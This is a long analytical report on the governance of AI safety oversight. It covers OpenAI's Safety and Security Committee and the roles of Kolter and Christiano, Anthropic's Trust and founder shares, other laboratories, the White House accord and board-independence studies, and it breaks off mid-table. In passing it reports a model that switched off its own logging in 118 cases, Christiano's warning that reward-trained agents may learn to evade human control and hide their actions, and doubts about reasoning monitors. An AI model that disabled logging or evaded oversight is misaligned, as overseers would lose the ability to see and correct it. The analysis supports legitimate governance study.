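Kolter, the SSC's chair, has a better position than an ordinary observer because OpenAI agreed on his terms with two states. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything the company regularly shares with its directors, and any extra material they get on safety and security.

The weakness is that Kolter's rights depend on what the company's directors receive. If executives reduce 118 incidents to "Logging issue found in testing; fixed", he gets the same one-line summary as the directors.

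Another clause could solve this problem. It requires the company to give the Foundation access to its employees, models and research, free of charge, where the Foundation reasonably needs them for its mission. Unlike a director's right to inspect records, this clause could let the SSC borrow engineers and computing power to run a missing test. If the company disputes what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. But the right belongs to the Foundation as a whole, so Kolter would need the support of his colleagues on its board, most of whom also sit on the company's board.

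The committee also needs staff to use these rights. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help the committee oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and six months later it still had no chief executive. Nathan Calvin co-signed the campaign's review. His optimism about the SSC in 2025 had depended partly on its hiring staff.

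Taylor's testimony in the Musk case also suggests this. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so he may have been talking only about research. Still, Taylor, who chairs both boards, did not mention that a committee of the nonprofit can stop a launch.

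### What OpenAI must tell the attorneys general

OpenAI must notify the California Attorney General before any material change to the SSC's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period, so the notice could be as short as a day. The memorandum requires 21 days' notice for other changes, including a change in who controls the company, a change to its mission and a cut in the Foundation's special voting rights. The Attorney General can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study these changes.

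The state must also receive the contract on the approval right, and any material amendment to it, "promptly", which could mean after the parties have signed. California's notice rule covers the committee's authority but not its membership, so the Foundation could replace Kolter without giving notice under that rule. Delaware obtained a right to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might include replacing him.

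The memorandum also requires members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee to be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior company executives every quarter. SSC members have no such duty. The attorney general could invite Kolter, the obvious person to ask about a delayed launch, but the memorandum would not require him to come.

Notice gives neither state a veto, but California can go to court over a breach of the memorandum, and OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the state's written consent. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices on 16 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The company called the suit unfair. It is unclear whether the suit relies on the memorandum. If it does, the unpublished contract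 could become evidence.

### Christiano's appointment

Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026. He also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The OpenAI Foundation described him as "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate".

Christiano also kept his post as a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates frontier models. Because of the conflict of interest, he will recuse himself there from everything that concerns OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including those of other companies' models. This stops a director of OpenAI's parent from judging OpenAI on the government's behalf or seeing confidential test results from its competitors. The government also loses his help with work he knows well.

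The recusal does not limit what Christiano does at OpenAI. The Foundation did not say whether he would take part in an SSC decision that affected his other employer, such as whether to give the government centre earlier access to a model.

Both states gave OpenAI one year from the restructuring, until late October 2026, to have a second director besides Kolter who sat only on the Foundation's board. Christiano joined about seven weeks before that deadline. An observer is not a director, so he satisfies the commitment as the Delaware Department of Justice describes it.

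California's wording is more awkward, because it requires "at least one current NFP director", in addition to the chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" refers to October 2025, when the parties signed, someone already on the Foundation's board had to give up a seat at the company, and a newcomer like Christiano does not count. If it refers to the deadline, he does. Not For Private Gain, which had little reason to be generous to OpenAI, restated the requirement without the word "current". Counting Christiano also fits the clause's apparent purpose of having another director with no duties to the company. The Foundation linked his appointment to its commitments to the two states but did not claim that it met this requirement.

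### What Christiano has said in public

On the day he joined, Christiano quantified his warning that the AI industry was not on track, putting the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He called these figures subjective beliefs and did not claim to have derived them from a model. The two figures imply a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years, if the first passes safely.

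His argument starts from the possibility that AI systems will soon do AI research by themselves. Each improvement would then produce better automated researchers, which would make the next improvement faster. He thought full automation could take from several months to several years. Developers train AI agents to maximize reward, which may teach the agents to evade human control and hide their actions. A sudden acceleration would leave people less time to correct such behaviour and would make a failure more harmful. He wrote that developers could reduce the risk on their own, including by slowing down when necessary, but that reducing it to an acceptable level would need national and international coordination.

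He went further in a November lecture in Toronto. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, a Romanian report based on Business Insider's, he told the audience that most of them would most likely die because of an AI accident and that there was a high risk of AI taking control within three years. Inc. Russia adds that he thought dangerous changes could come within six to twelve months and presented this as his own assessment.

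He also said in Toronto that nobody had yet shown current methods of controlling advanced AI to be effective. His examples were using weaker models to supervise stronger ones and monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI has long treated such monitoring as a core part of its safety research, so he was publicly doubting a kind of safeguard that he has to assess as a member of the SSC. Executives who expected his appointment to reassure the public would not have welcomed this, which is fair evidence that they do not control what he says about the technology.

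Kolter has been much quieter. He had not commented publicly on that summer's security incidents by 10 September, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report. His disclosures about delays came in court, where he had to answer. His silence leaves outsiders with little evidence of his independence, but it does not show that he lacks it, because executives might tell a chair less if he regularly discussed the committee's business in public.

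### The five-part test applied to Kolter and Christiano

The table applies the five parts of independence to both men and splits money into three rows. "Not stated" marks a point that neither the states' published terms nor OpenAI's announcements settle.

| Part of independence | Kolter | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Money: pay | Not stated | Not stated |
| Money: past employment or equity | No past job at OpenAI mentioned; equity not stated | Led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021; remaining equity not stated |
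| Money: business ties | Not For Private Gain lists none; full interests not stated | Runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit; any funding from OpenAI or the Foundation not stated |
| Appointment and removal: who can remove him | Not stated | Not stated |
| Information | Everything the company's directors regularly receive, and any extra safety material they get | Attends the company's board as an observer; right to its papers not stated |
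| Authority: vote | Votes on the Foundation's board and the SSC, but not on the company's board | Same as Kolter |
| Freedom to speak | Treats the committee's proceedings as confidential; has testified about delays | Speaks openly about risks across the industry; limits on discussing the committee not stated |

Most of the gaps concern money and removal, the first subjects examined under company law and by stock exchanges. Some would be easy to fill. American charities must list their directors' pay in annual tax returns, so Christiano's pay should eventually become public, but the returns would not show whether he kept shares from his time as an employee. If he did, their value may have risen a great deal since 2021, and every launch he reviews could affect it. A short public statement that he had sold his shares, or never had any, would fill this gap.

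The Foundation might also fund his nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, because it plans to spend heavily on making society more resilient to AI and the center works on a closely related problem. A grant would not necessarily influence him, but the public should know about it before judging how independent he is.

It is harder to assess how easily Kolter and Christiano could be removed. Shareholders cannot vote them off the company's board because neither is a director there, which is an advantage of sitting only on the Foundation's board. Their fellow Foundation directors are more likely to remove them, since a board normally chooses the members of its own committees. Three safety-focused directors lost their seats after Altman's return in 2023, which gives Kolter and Christiano a precedent to consider. A fixed term, with removal only for misconduct, would protect them better.

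Kolter also has the advantage in the information row, because the states obtained observation rights for the committee's chair, a post he holds. The Foundation may have given Christiano the same access by private agreement. If it has not, the company could withhold papers from Christiano, the SSC member who knows most about how its models might go wrong, and he would have to get them through Kolter.

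### Whether the committee should come from the board

The SSC's members are directors of a charity, so they owe legal duties to its mission, and two attorneys general can act if they neglect those duties. OpenAI could instead have given the committee's work to outside experts with no seat on either board. Those experts would have fewer ties to the executives, but only the powers that the board chose to delegate to them.

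Some overlap with the company's board is useful too. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman sit on both boards, so they can raise a safety problem while the company is still setting its budgets and launch dates. As directors of a Delaware company, they have a legal right to its records, while Kolter and Christiano depend on the agreements with the states for access. Executives may also be more open with directors they work with regularly, as Adams and Ferreira's model of friendly boards would predict.

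The same overlap makes it harder for the three to act as a check. They help plan a launch at the company, then have to decide on the committee whether it is too dangerous. Not For Private Gain expressed doubt that even conscientious directors acting in good faith could consistently keep the two roles apart. Stopping the launch might mean admitting that they had approved a bad plan a few months earlier. The charter directs them to ignore shareholders' interests in both roles, but it cannot make them neutral about their own past decisions.

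Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), arguing that it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. This is an overstatement, since the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, although it quickly rehired him, and Kolter has since testified about the two delays. But OpenAI has done little to answer the criticism. The company did not respond when the news organisation CalMatters asked what would protect the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

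If Christiano's arrival is the only change to the committee since September 2024, the three shared directors hold a majority of its five seats. OpenAI has not published the committee's voting rule, but if it decides by majority, Kolter and Christiano could not halt a launch without the vote of at least one shared director. Replacing one of the three with a director who sits only on the Foundation's board would give Foundation-only directors the majority, and two members would still have a legal right to the company's records. The California memorandum would not prevent this change.

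## What other laboratories' documents and the White House accord provide

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release because two attorneys general insisted on it. At Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, a safety board member's position depends mainly on who holds the votes to elect and remove directors. Anthropic has given many of those votes to outsiders. At Meta and xAI, each company's chief executive holds most of the power.

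### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the company's main innovation as the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect part of the board and are meant to have no financial stake in the company.

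The Trust holds a special class of stock, called Class T, which lets it elect and remove certain directors. The stock carries no right to profits, and the trustees cannot sell it, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. A successful launch therefore adds nothing to the stock's value. This protection covers the trustees but does not by itself stop the directors they elect from owning ordinary shares.

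The Trust cannot dismiss anyone who works at Anthropic. In 2023 a company spokesperson told TheWrap that this included the chief executive, Dario Amodei (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no direct power to dismiss him in the 2026 prospectus. If the trustees lost confidence in him, they would have to elect directors who shared their view and had enough votes on the board to replace him.

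That extra step did not convince everyone that Anthropic would avoid a crisis like OpenAI's in November 2023. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, assured worried investors and customers that the same thing could not happen there. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it designed the Trust, told TheWrap that a similar crisis could happen at Anthropic.

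The Trust's share of the board grew in stages tied to dates and to the money Anthropic raised. In late 2023 it elected one of five directors. By October 2026 it was entitled to elect four of seven but had filled only three of those seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis of the company's charter. The Trust's three directors were Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The other three were Amodei; his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

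The empty seat mattered because the charter let the chief executive break ties. If the Trust's three directors had voted to delay a model and the other three had voted to release it, Amodei would have decided. The trustees could have prevented such a tie by filling the seat.

### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the existing trustees elect new ones, so the chief executive has no formal say in whether a trustee stays. A trustee who irritates the others could still lose the seat within a year. A longer term would protect trustees better but would make a bad choice harder to correct.

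Anthropic says the Trust's arrangements are designed to insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company. A fee for serving would be compatible with that, but if executives could raise or cut the fee, trustees would have a reason to please them.

Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, chairs the Trust. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background is in law and international affairs, joined in January 2026. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. It also names Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the national security expert Richard Fontaine as trustees. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

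Christiano, an AI safety specialist now on OpenAI's SSC, was a member of the Trust in 2023. Without someone like him, the trustees can still judge whether a director is honest and asks hard questions, but they will find it difficult to tell whether that director has missed a flaw in an evaluation. They could hire an adviser for this. The lack of expertise affects both the Trust's choice of directors and its advice to Anthropic's leadership on major decisions about AI risk.

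In its 2023 description of the Trust, Anthropic said that trustees would receive notice of actions that could significantly change the company or its business. A merger would probably qualify, but a worrying test result might not. Anthropic also said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained seats.

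Outsiders had trouble checking how large a supermajority of shareholders was needed to override the Trust. In early October 2026 loops found nothing in the charter that let shareholders do so, and inferred that any such rule must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. The threshold matters a lot to a trustee thinking about opposing the company, because the Trust's legal right to elect directors would be worth much less if three or four large investors could abolish the Trust together.

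### The founders' share

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after reorganising its shares. The public bought Class A shares, which have one vote each. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share through a company named Founder LLC. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, and issuing more Class A shares does not dilute it. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of them control it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

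The founders' share decides shareholder proposals and elections for the board seats that the Trust does not fill. It also keeps Anthropic's biggest backers from taking control. Google and Amazon each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Both receive some shares with no ordinary votes.

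The Tech Portal reports that the Trust elects four of the seven directors. According to HeadTopics, the Trust elects three by itself, and the other shareholders, led by the founders, elect three. In that account, the Trust nominates the seventh director, who can join or leave only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. thezvi also treats one of the Trust's seats as an exception. The two counts are compatible if the seventh director is formally one of the Trust's four.

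This director could decide the outcome when the board is divided over safety, for example if the Trust's three directors want to hold back a model and the other three want to release it. The Trust cannot replace a seventh director who sides with the founders unless the nominating committee agrees. The founders cannot easily remove one who sides with the Trust, because the Trust would have to elect a successor. This makes the director unusually secure, but both sides have to accept that person first, and the founders are unlikely to accept someone they expect to vote against them. If the two sides cannot agree, the seat may stay empty. The chief executive would then decide tied votes if the tie-breaking rule survived the reorganisation.

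Daniela Amodei, a founder of Anthropic, chairs its board and sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to choose nominees. It exempts controlled companies, and Anthropic counts as one because of the Trust's power over its board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The Trust was created to limit the founders' power, but it has also given Anthropic the legal basis for putting a founder on the committee that vets directors. Anthropic's audit and pay committees consist entirely of independent directors, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

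The founders may also be able to overrule the Trust if employees agree, according to thezvi's reading of the prospectus. Employees vote on certain matters through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the Anthropic stock they pledge to charity. Those who pledge the most, and so get the most votes, may be especially committed to the company's mission. But employees who like and trust their founders are an uncertain check on them, as Altman's return to OpenAI showed. The Trust would be most useful when founders and employees agreed with each other and were wrong.

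### What a delay would cost Anthropic

The listing makes a delay more visible because investors' reaction will appear immediately in the share price. Dario Amodei's disclosed holding of about 245 million shares was worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. That count overstates what he owns because it includes options and some shares he only votes on behalf of others. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces their personal gain from a launch but leaves their charities with a financial interest in it.

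Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion is due within twelve months, or nearly $6 billion a month, and the company owes much of it even if it does not use the computing power. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could survive a long delay to a model, but it would have to keep paying for chips during that time.

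On safety questions, Anthropic's directors may weigh these costs against the danger, which OpenAI's charter forbids its directors to do. NDTV Profit notes that Anthropic warns investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose. The warning makes it harder for shareholders to complain about a delay but does not require the board to order one.

The founders' control will end once most of them have left and the Class F share is gone. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL. Staggered terms protect directors from sudden removal by shareholders, even if those directors have become complacent.

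### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of Narasimhan and Liddell. The Trust chose both, and neither is a founder or an employee, so their appointment gives them a stronger claim to independence than most of OpenAI's committee has. Neither made his career in AI research, but Anthropic says that Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. Someone who has run drug trials will know what it is like to hold back an expensive product because the evidence is weak, which may help him more than knowing how to train a model.

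KSL names the committee's members but does not describe a power to stop a launch. If the committee has no such power, Narasimhan and Liddell would have to take an objection to the full board, where they have two of the seven votes.

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards for a model were good enough, then shared their decision with the board and the Trust before going ahead. The directors therefore heard in time to object, but from the two executives whose decision they were checking.

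Under that version, staff could also report breaches of the policy anonymously and were promised protection from retaliation. Reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer went to one or more directors, and all others went to that officer first. In the earlier example of the model that switched off its logging, the researcher might not have been able to use this channel, because her manager had not clearly broken the policy. A channel for any serious safety concern would have served her better.

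### Google's councils and DeepMind's bid for autonomy

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has two safety councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by DeepMind's chief operating officer, reviews research and products against the company's AI principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from more powerful systems. Both are made up of employees, so they resemble OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group more than its SSC. Their members can know the models very well, but their careers depend on the executives they advise.

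DeepMind's founders once wanted stronger oversight, and when Google bought the company in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board but never publicly named the members. An anonymous board may have been able to speak frankly to Google, but outsiders could not find out whether its members had ties to the company or whether it ever disagreed with anyone.

DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, partly because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing to this. Google had little reason to agree, since it was paying for DeepMind's research and wanted to use the results, and the founders could not insist because they had already sold the company. A laboratory that wants outside control of safety would do better to write it into the terms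 of the sale, with a date and named members, than to rely on a promise to create it later.

Final authority lies with the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, sit on that board and together have held just over half of the shareholders' votes in recent years. In 2025, to settle a shareholder lawsuit over competition law, Alphabet agreed to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance. Such a committee could also take on AI safety, but directors who spend most of their meetings on competition cases may have little time for model evaluations.

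### Controlling shareholders at Meta and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairs its board. His special shares carry ten votes each, which gives him about 60% of the shareholders' votes and lets him decide alone who sits on the board.

A Meta director can meet every stock-exchange test of independence and still owe the seat to Zuckerberg, whose vote decides whether directors get another term. He can therefore influence directors who want to be re-elected without threatening them, and a director who does not want another term can resist him for a few months at most. Under these conditions, the best candidates for a safety role are people who would lose little by leaving and whose public resignation would embarrass the company.

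Other shareholders have little power to help such a director. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety. For years before that, Meta had resisted shareholders who raised the subject at annual meetings. They could put a proposal to a vote but could not pass it if Zuckerberg opposed it.

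Meta's 2019 privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) shows how a regulator can restrain a controlling shareholder. It required a privacy committee of independent directors, nominated by a separate independent committee and removable only by a supermajority. An outside assessor had to report to the privacy committee every quarter, and the company had to appoint compliance officers whom the committee, not Mark Zuckerberg, could dismiss. A safety committee with the same protections would have members who were hard to remove and two sources of information that the chief executive did not control.

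Even so, in 2023 the FTC accused Meta of failing to comply fully with the order and said the assessor had found gaps in its privacy programme. Meta disputed the accusations. The episode suggests that such a committee can help a regulator learn of problems even if it doesn't prevent them.

xAI has moved the other way. Elon Musk founded it in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, and it gave up that status the following year. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought it in February 2026 and listed its own shares in June. The Straits Times says that the listing concentrated power with Musk, whereas Anthropic's plan spreads it among seven founders. A director who worried about an xAI model would have to raise it on the board of a company that also launches rockets and runs a satellite network, in front of a chief executive who controls all of these businesses.

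Shareholders could also find it difficult to sue that board. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, where a 2025 law lets listed companies require shareholders to hold a combined stake of up to 3% before they can bring some lawsuits. At SpaceX's offer-price valuation of about $1.77 trillion, a 3% stake would be worth around $53 billion.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it, while Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign. The text is one page long. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out its four layers:

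1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons, and makes sure that its models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the safeguards work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

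The fourth layer also makes the committee responsible for ensuring that the company fixes the problems, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The layer's most valuable feature is the second source of reports. In the logging example, an auditor who had seen the 118 cases could have reported them to the committee, and so could the internal team, since logging is one of the controls it would check.

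But the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The published accounts also mention no independence test for directors, no minimum committee size and no power to stop a launch. Zuckerberg could choose three directors who satisfy Nasdaq's rules, give them a summary of the auditor's report and say that Meta had complied. Making a committee responsible for fixing problems is of little use if it cannot delay a launch until they are fixed.

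*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump described it as "morally binding". The missing definitions could still be added, because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and the text allows for the accord's measures to become law later. The companies themselves would write the first draft of those standards.

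OpenAI and Anthropic each have a committee with named members. OpenAI's is older than the accord, and Anthropic's appeared in its public filing four weeks after the signing, although that does not show that the accord prompted it. No one has defined what the accord means by "independent", so it is unclear whether OpenAI's committee qualifies. A strict definition might exclude the three members who also sit on the company's board. An equally reasonable definition might require them, because the accord asks for a committee of the company's board, and OpenAI's committee, the SSC, is a committee of the Foundation's board.

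### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company can use the Code to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the provisions on boards. Meta refused to sign, though the Act still applies to it.

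The Code asks companies to divide responsibility for severe risks among four roles: overseeing how the company handles the risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is effective. A company meets the oversight part if it assigns that role to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to a suitable independent body. The executive who supports and monitors the work must not also run research or product development that could create the risk. This restriction goes further than the accord, which does not specify who may lead its internal team.

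Each role must also have enough money, staff, information and computing power. A safety committee could cite this provision if it cannot get an important test run because all the chips are in use, and so could the researcher in the logging example. Under the Code, companies also must not retaliate against workers who report severe risks to the authorities, and must inform staff of their whistleblower policy every year.

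The Code does not give the oversight committee a veto over releases, and an ordinary audit committee can fill the role. The Code's advantage over the accord is that the European Commission can demand documents from AI companies under the Act and fine those that break it, so a company that named a committee but never briefed it would run some risk of being caught.

### The five companies compared

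In the table, "accord reports" are the reports from internal teams and outside auditors that signatories promised to give a board committee.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The Foundation's board | The Trust elects a majority of directors; one needs the nominating committee's consent | Alphabet's shareholders; two founders have about half the votes | Zuckerberg's votes decide | SpaceX's shareholders, with power concentrated in Musk |
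| Removal | Most likely fellow Foundation directors | The Trust can remove its directors, with the same exception | Alphabet's shareholders | Zuckerberg's votes decide; the 2019 privacy terms require a supermajority for that committee | SpaceX's shareholders, with power concentrated in Musk |
| Information | The SSC's chair attends company board meetings and receives directors' regular papers; accord reports | Accord reports; the Trust's 2023 design includes notice of major changes | Accord reports; staff councils review models | Accord reports | Accord reports |
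| Power to stop a release | The SSC can halt one | The full board | Alphabet's full board | The full board, which Zuckerberg can replace | SpaceX's full board |
| Publication | Agreement with California public; 2024 board resolution private | Prospectus public; trust agreement private in early October 2026 | Names of the 2014 ethics board never released | Privacy settlement public | SpaceX files reports as a listed company |

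## What statistical studies and surveys have measured

A safety committee can have strong formal powers that its members seldom use. There are too few frontier laboratories to test statistically which committees work, but economists have plenty of data on ordinary listed companies and banks. They have mostly measured profits, pay and dismissals, so their results apply to safety only by analogy. Surveys of safety staff are more directly relevant, provided that staff aren't afraid to answer honestly.

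### Outside directors and company performance

Bhagat and Black (1998), in *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, studied large American companies over a long period and found that those whose boards were more independent did not perform better. They measured independence by subtracting the share of insiders from the share of independent directors. A board of ten with seven independent directors, two executives and one retired employee, who counts as neither, would score 0.5.

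This does not prove that independent directors are useless, because companies do not choose their boards at random. Bhagat and Black also found that companies with low profits tended to make their boards more independent. If struggling companies add independent directors who help a little, those companies may look only average. A comparison of laboratories would have the same flaw, since a laboratory might strengthen its safety committee just after an accident.

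*When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) avoided much of this problem by studying companies that were required to change their boards. New American rules introduced between 1999 and 2003 required listed companies to have fully independent audit committees, and then boards with a majority of independent directors. Some companies already complied in 2000, while others had to appoint new directors. The economists compared how the two groups' performance had changed by 2005.

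On average, adding outside directors made no clear difference, but the effect depended on how hard it was for an outsider to learn about the company. Duchin and colleagues estimated this difficulty from the number of stock analysts who followed each company, how much their profit forecasts differed, and how wrong those forecasts proved. *The Puzzle of Independent Directors* (Tung, 2011) gives the results for the quarter of companies that were easiest to learn about and the quarter that were hardest. Each figure in the table is the change associated with a 10% increase in outside directors' share of the board. Tobin's Q compares the market value of a company's assets with the cost of replacing them.

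| Measure | Information cheapest | Information most expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 1.3% higher | 1.7% lower |
| Tobin's Q | 8.1% higher | 15.8% lower |
| Annual stock return | 3.8% higher | 2.4% lower |

On safety, a frontier laboratory probably belongs in the right-hand column, because analysts cannot see how its newest model behaves in testing, even if they can forecast its revenue well. For a safety committee, the better response to these figures is to make information easier for the outsiders to get, for example by giving them their own technical staff. An executive could instead cite the figures as a reason to have fewer outsiders on the board.

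Tung doubts that analysts' forecasts are a good guide to what directors know. Directors see far more of a company than analysts do, and companies can influence forecasts through the guidance they give. The study also found that directors' financial expertise, academic posts and executive jobs elsewhere made no significant difference to performance. This is weak evidence against appointing AI researchers, because the study's category for academics does not separate professors of machine learning from professors of history.

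A rule that requires independence may also change less than it appears to. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) explains that some companies met the new American rules without replacing anyone, because the definition of independence allowed them to reclassify existing directors. *Friendly directors and the cost of regulatory compliance* (Wintoki and Xi, 2019) found that companies also replaced insiders with outsiders who had social ties to management. The White House accord asks for an independent committee without defining one, so its signatories could reclassify existing directors or appoint outsiders with such ties.

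### Directors with ties to the chief executive

The economists Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim looked for social ties between directors and chief executives at the 100 largest American companies from 1996 to 2005. According to Tung, they checked whether each director shared a university, military service, a home region, an academic subject or an industry with the chief executive. Sharing a university counted only if the two were born within three years of each other. They classified directors with two or more ties as socially dependent, even those who passed the usual financial and family tests.

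Boards on which most directors passed both the usual tests of independence and the tests of social independence paid the chief executive $3.3 million less on average, in a sample where average pay was $12.8 million. Passing only the usual tests made no significant difference to pay. Chief executives were also less likely to lose their jobs if their boards were socially dependent.

Applied strictly, this test would rule out many of the people best qualified to oversee AI safety. A researcher who studied computer science and worked in AI shares two ties with any chief executive who did the same, even if they have never met. She may well be generous about his salary and still refuse to approve a model she thinks is dangerous. A committee can include both her and someone from outside the field, who can ask why she is giving the chief executive the benefit of the doubt.

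*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) used a simpler sign of influence. It counted directors as "co-opted" if they joined the board after the chief executive took office, on the theory that the chief executive had a say in choosing them. The data covered about 1,500 large, medium and small American listed companies from 1996 to 2010. On average, 69% of directors were independent by the usual definition, but 47% were co-opted. Only about a third were independent and had joined the board before the chief executive took office.

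The economists then asked whether boards dismissed chief executives after poor stock returns. The link between returns and dismissal weakened by almost two-thirds when the co-opted share rose one standard deviation above the average, from 47% to 79%, and nearly disappeared on a fully co-opted board. The usual measure of independence had no significant effect on this link. Chief executives with more co-opted boards also received higher pay and spent more on buildings and equipment, even when the co-opted directors were formally independent.

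The study's measure of dismissal is rough. It counts every chief executive who left before 60 as dismissed, so it includes someone who resigned at 55 because of illness and misses someone the board fired at 62. But Coles and colleagues also compared each company with itself over time and used the same rule changes as Duchin and colleagues to check whether co-option was the cause, and their results mostly held.

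The measure is harder to apply to laboratories. If Christiano's arrival is the only change to OpenAI's SSC since September 2024, four of its five members are co-opted, because only D'Angelo was a director before Altman's return in 2023. That is a fair warning about the committee as a whole, but less fair to Christiano, whose appointment followed a promise to two states to add a director from outside the company's board. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei has been chief executive since the company's founding, so even a director whom the Trust elected over his objections would count as co-opted. Anthropic and Meta would therefore get similar scores, although Zuckerberg chooses Meta's directors and Amodei does not choose the Trust's. For a founder-led laboratory, finding out who proposed each director and who could have rejected the choice is more useful.

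Hasan and Miah (2025), in *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, reviewed 30 articles. One found more misstatements in company accounts where the audit committee was co-opted. This finding is closer to safety oversight than the studies of pay are, because audit committees and safety committees both have to question reports that managers would like them to accept. Other articles found benefits. Companies with co-opted boards spent more on research, perhaps because their chief executives worried less about short-term results. The same protection could help a chief executive who wanted to delay a risky model despite pressure from shareholders, so a co-opted board is most dangerous when the chief executive wants to move quickly.

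### Risk officers at American banks

Banks offer a closer comparison, because they employ staff to restrain colleagues who profit from taking risks. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They used each group's public filings to build an index of how strong and independent its risk controls were. The table lists the index's six components beside versions that could apply to a laboratory.

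| Component of the bank index | Possible version for a laboratory |
|---|---|
| The bank has a chief risk officer | One person is responsible for safety across the laboratory |
| The risk officer is an executive | The head of safety is an executive |
| The risk officer is among the five best-paid executives | The head of safety is among the five best-paid executives |
| The risk officer's pay as a share of the chief executive's | The head of safety's pay as a share of the chief executive's |
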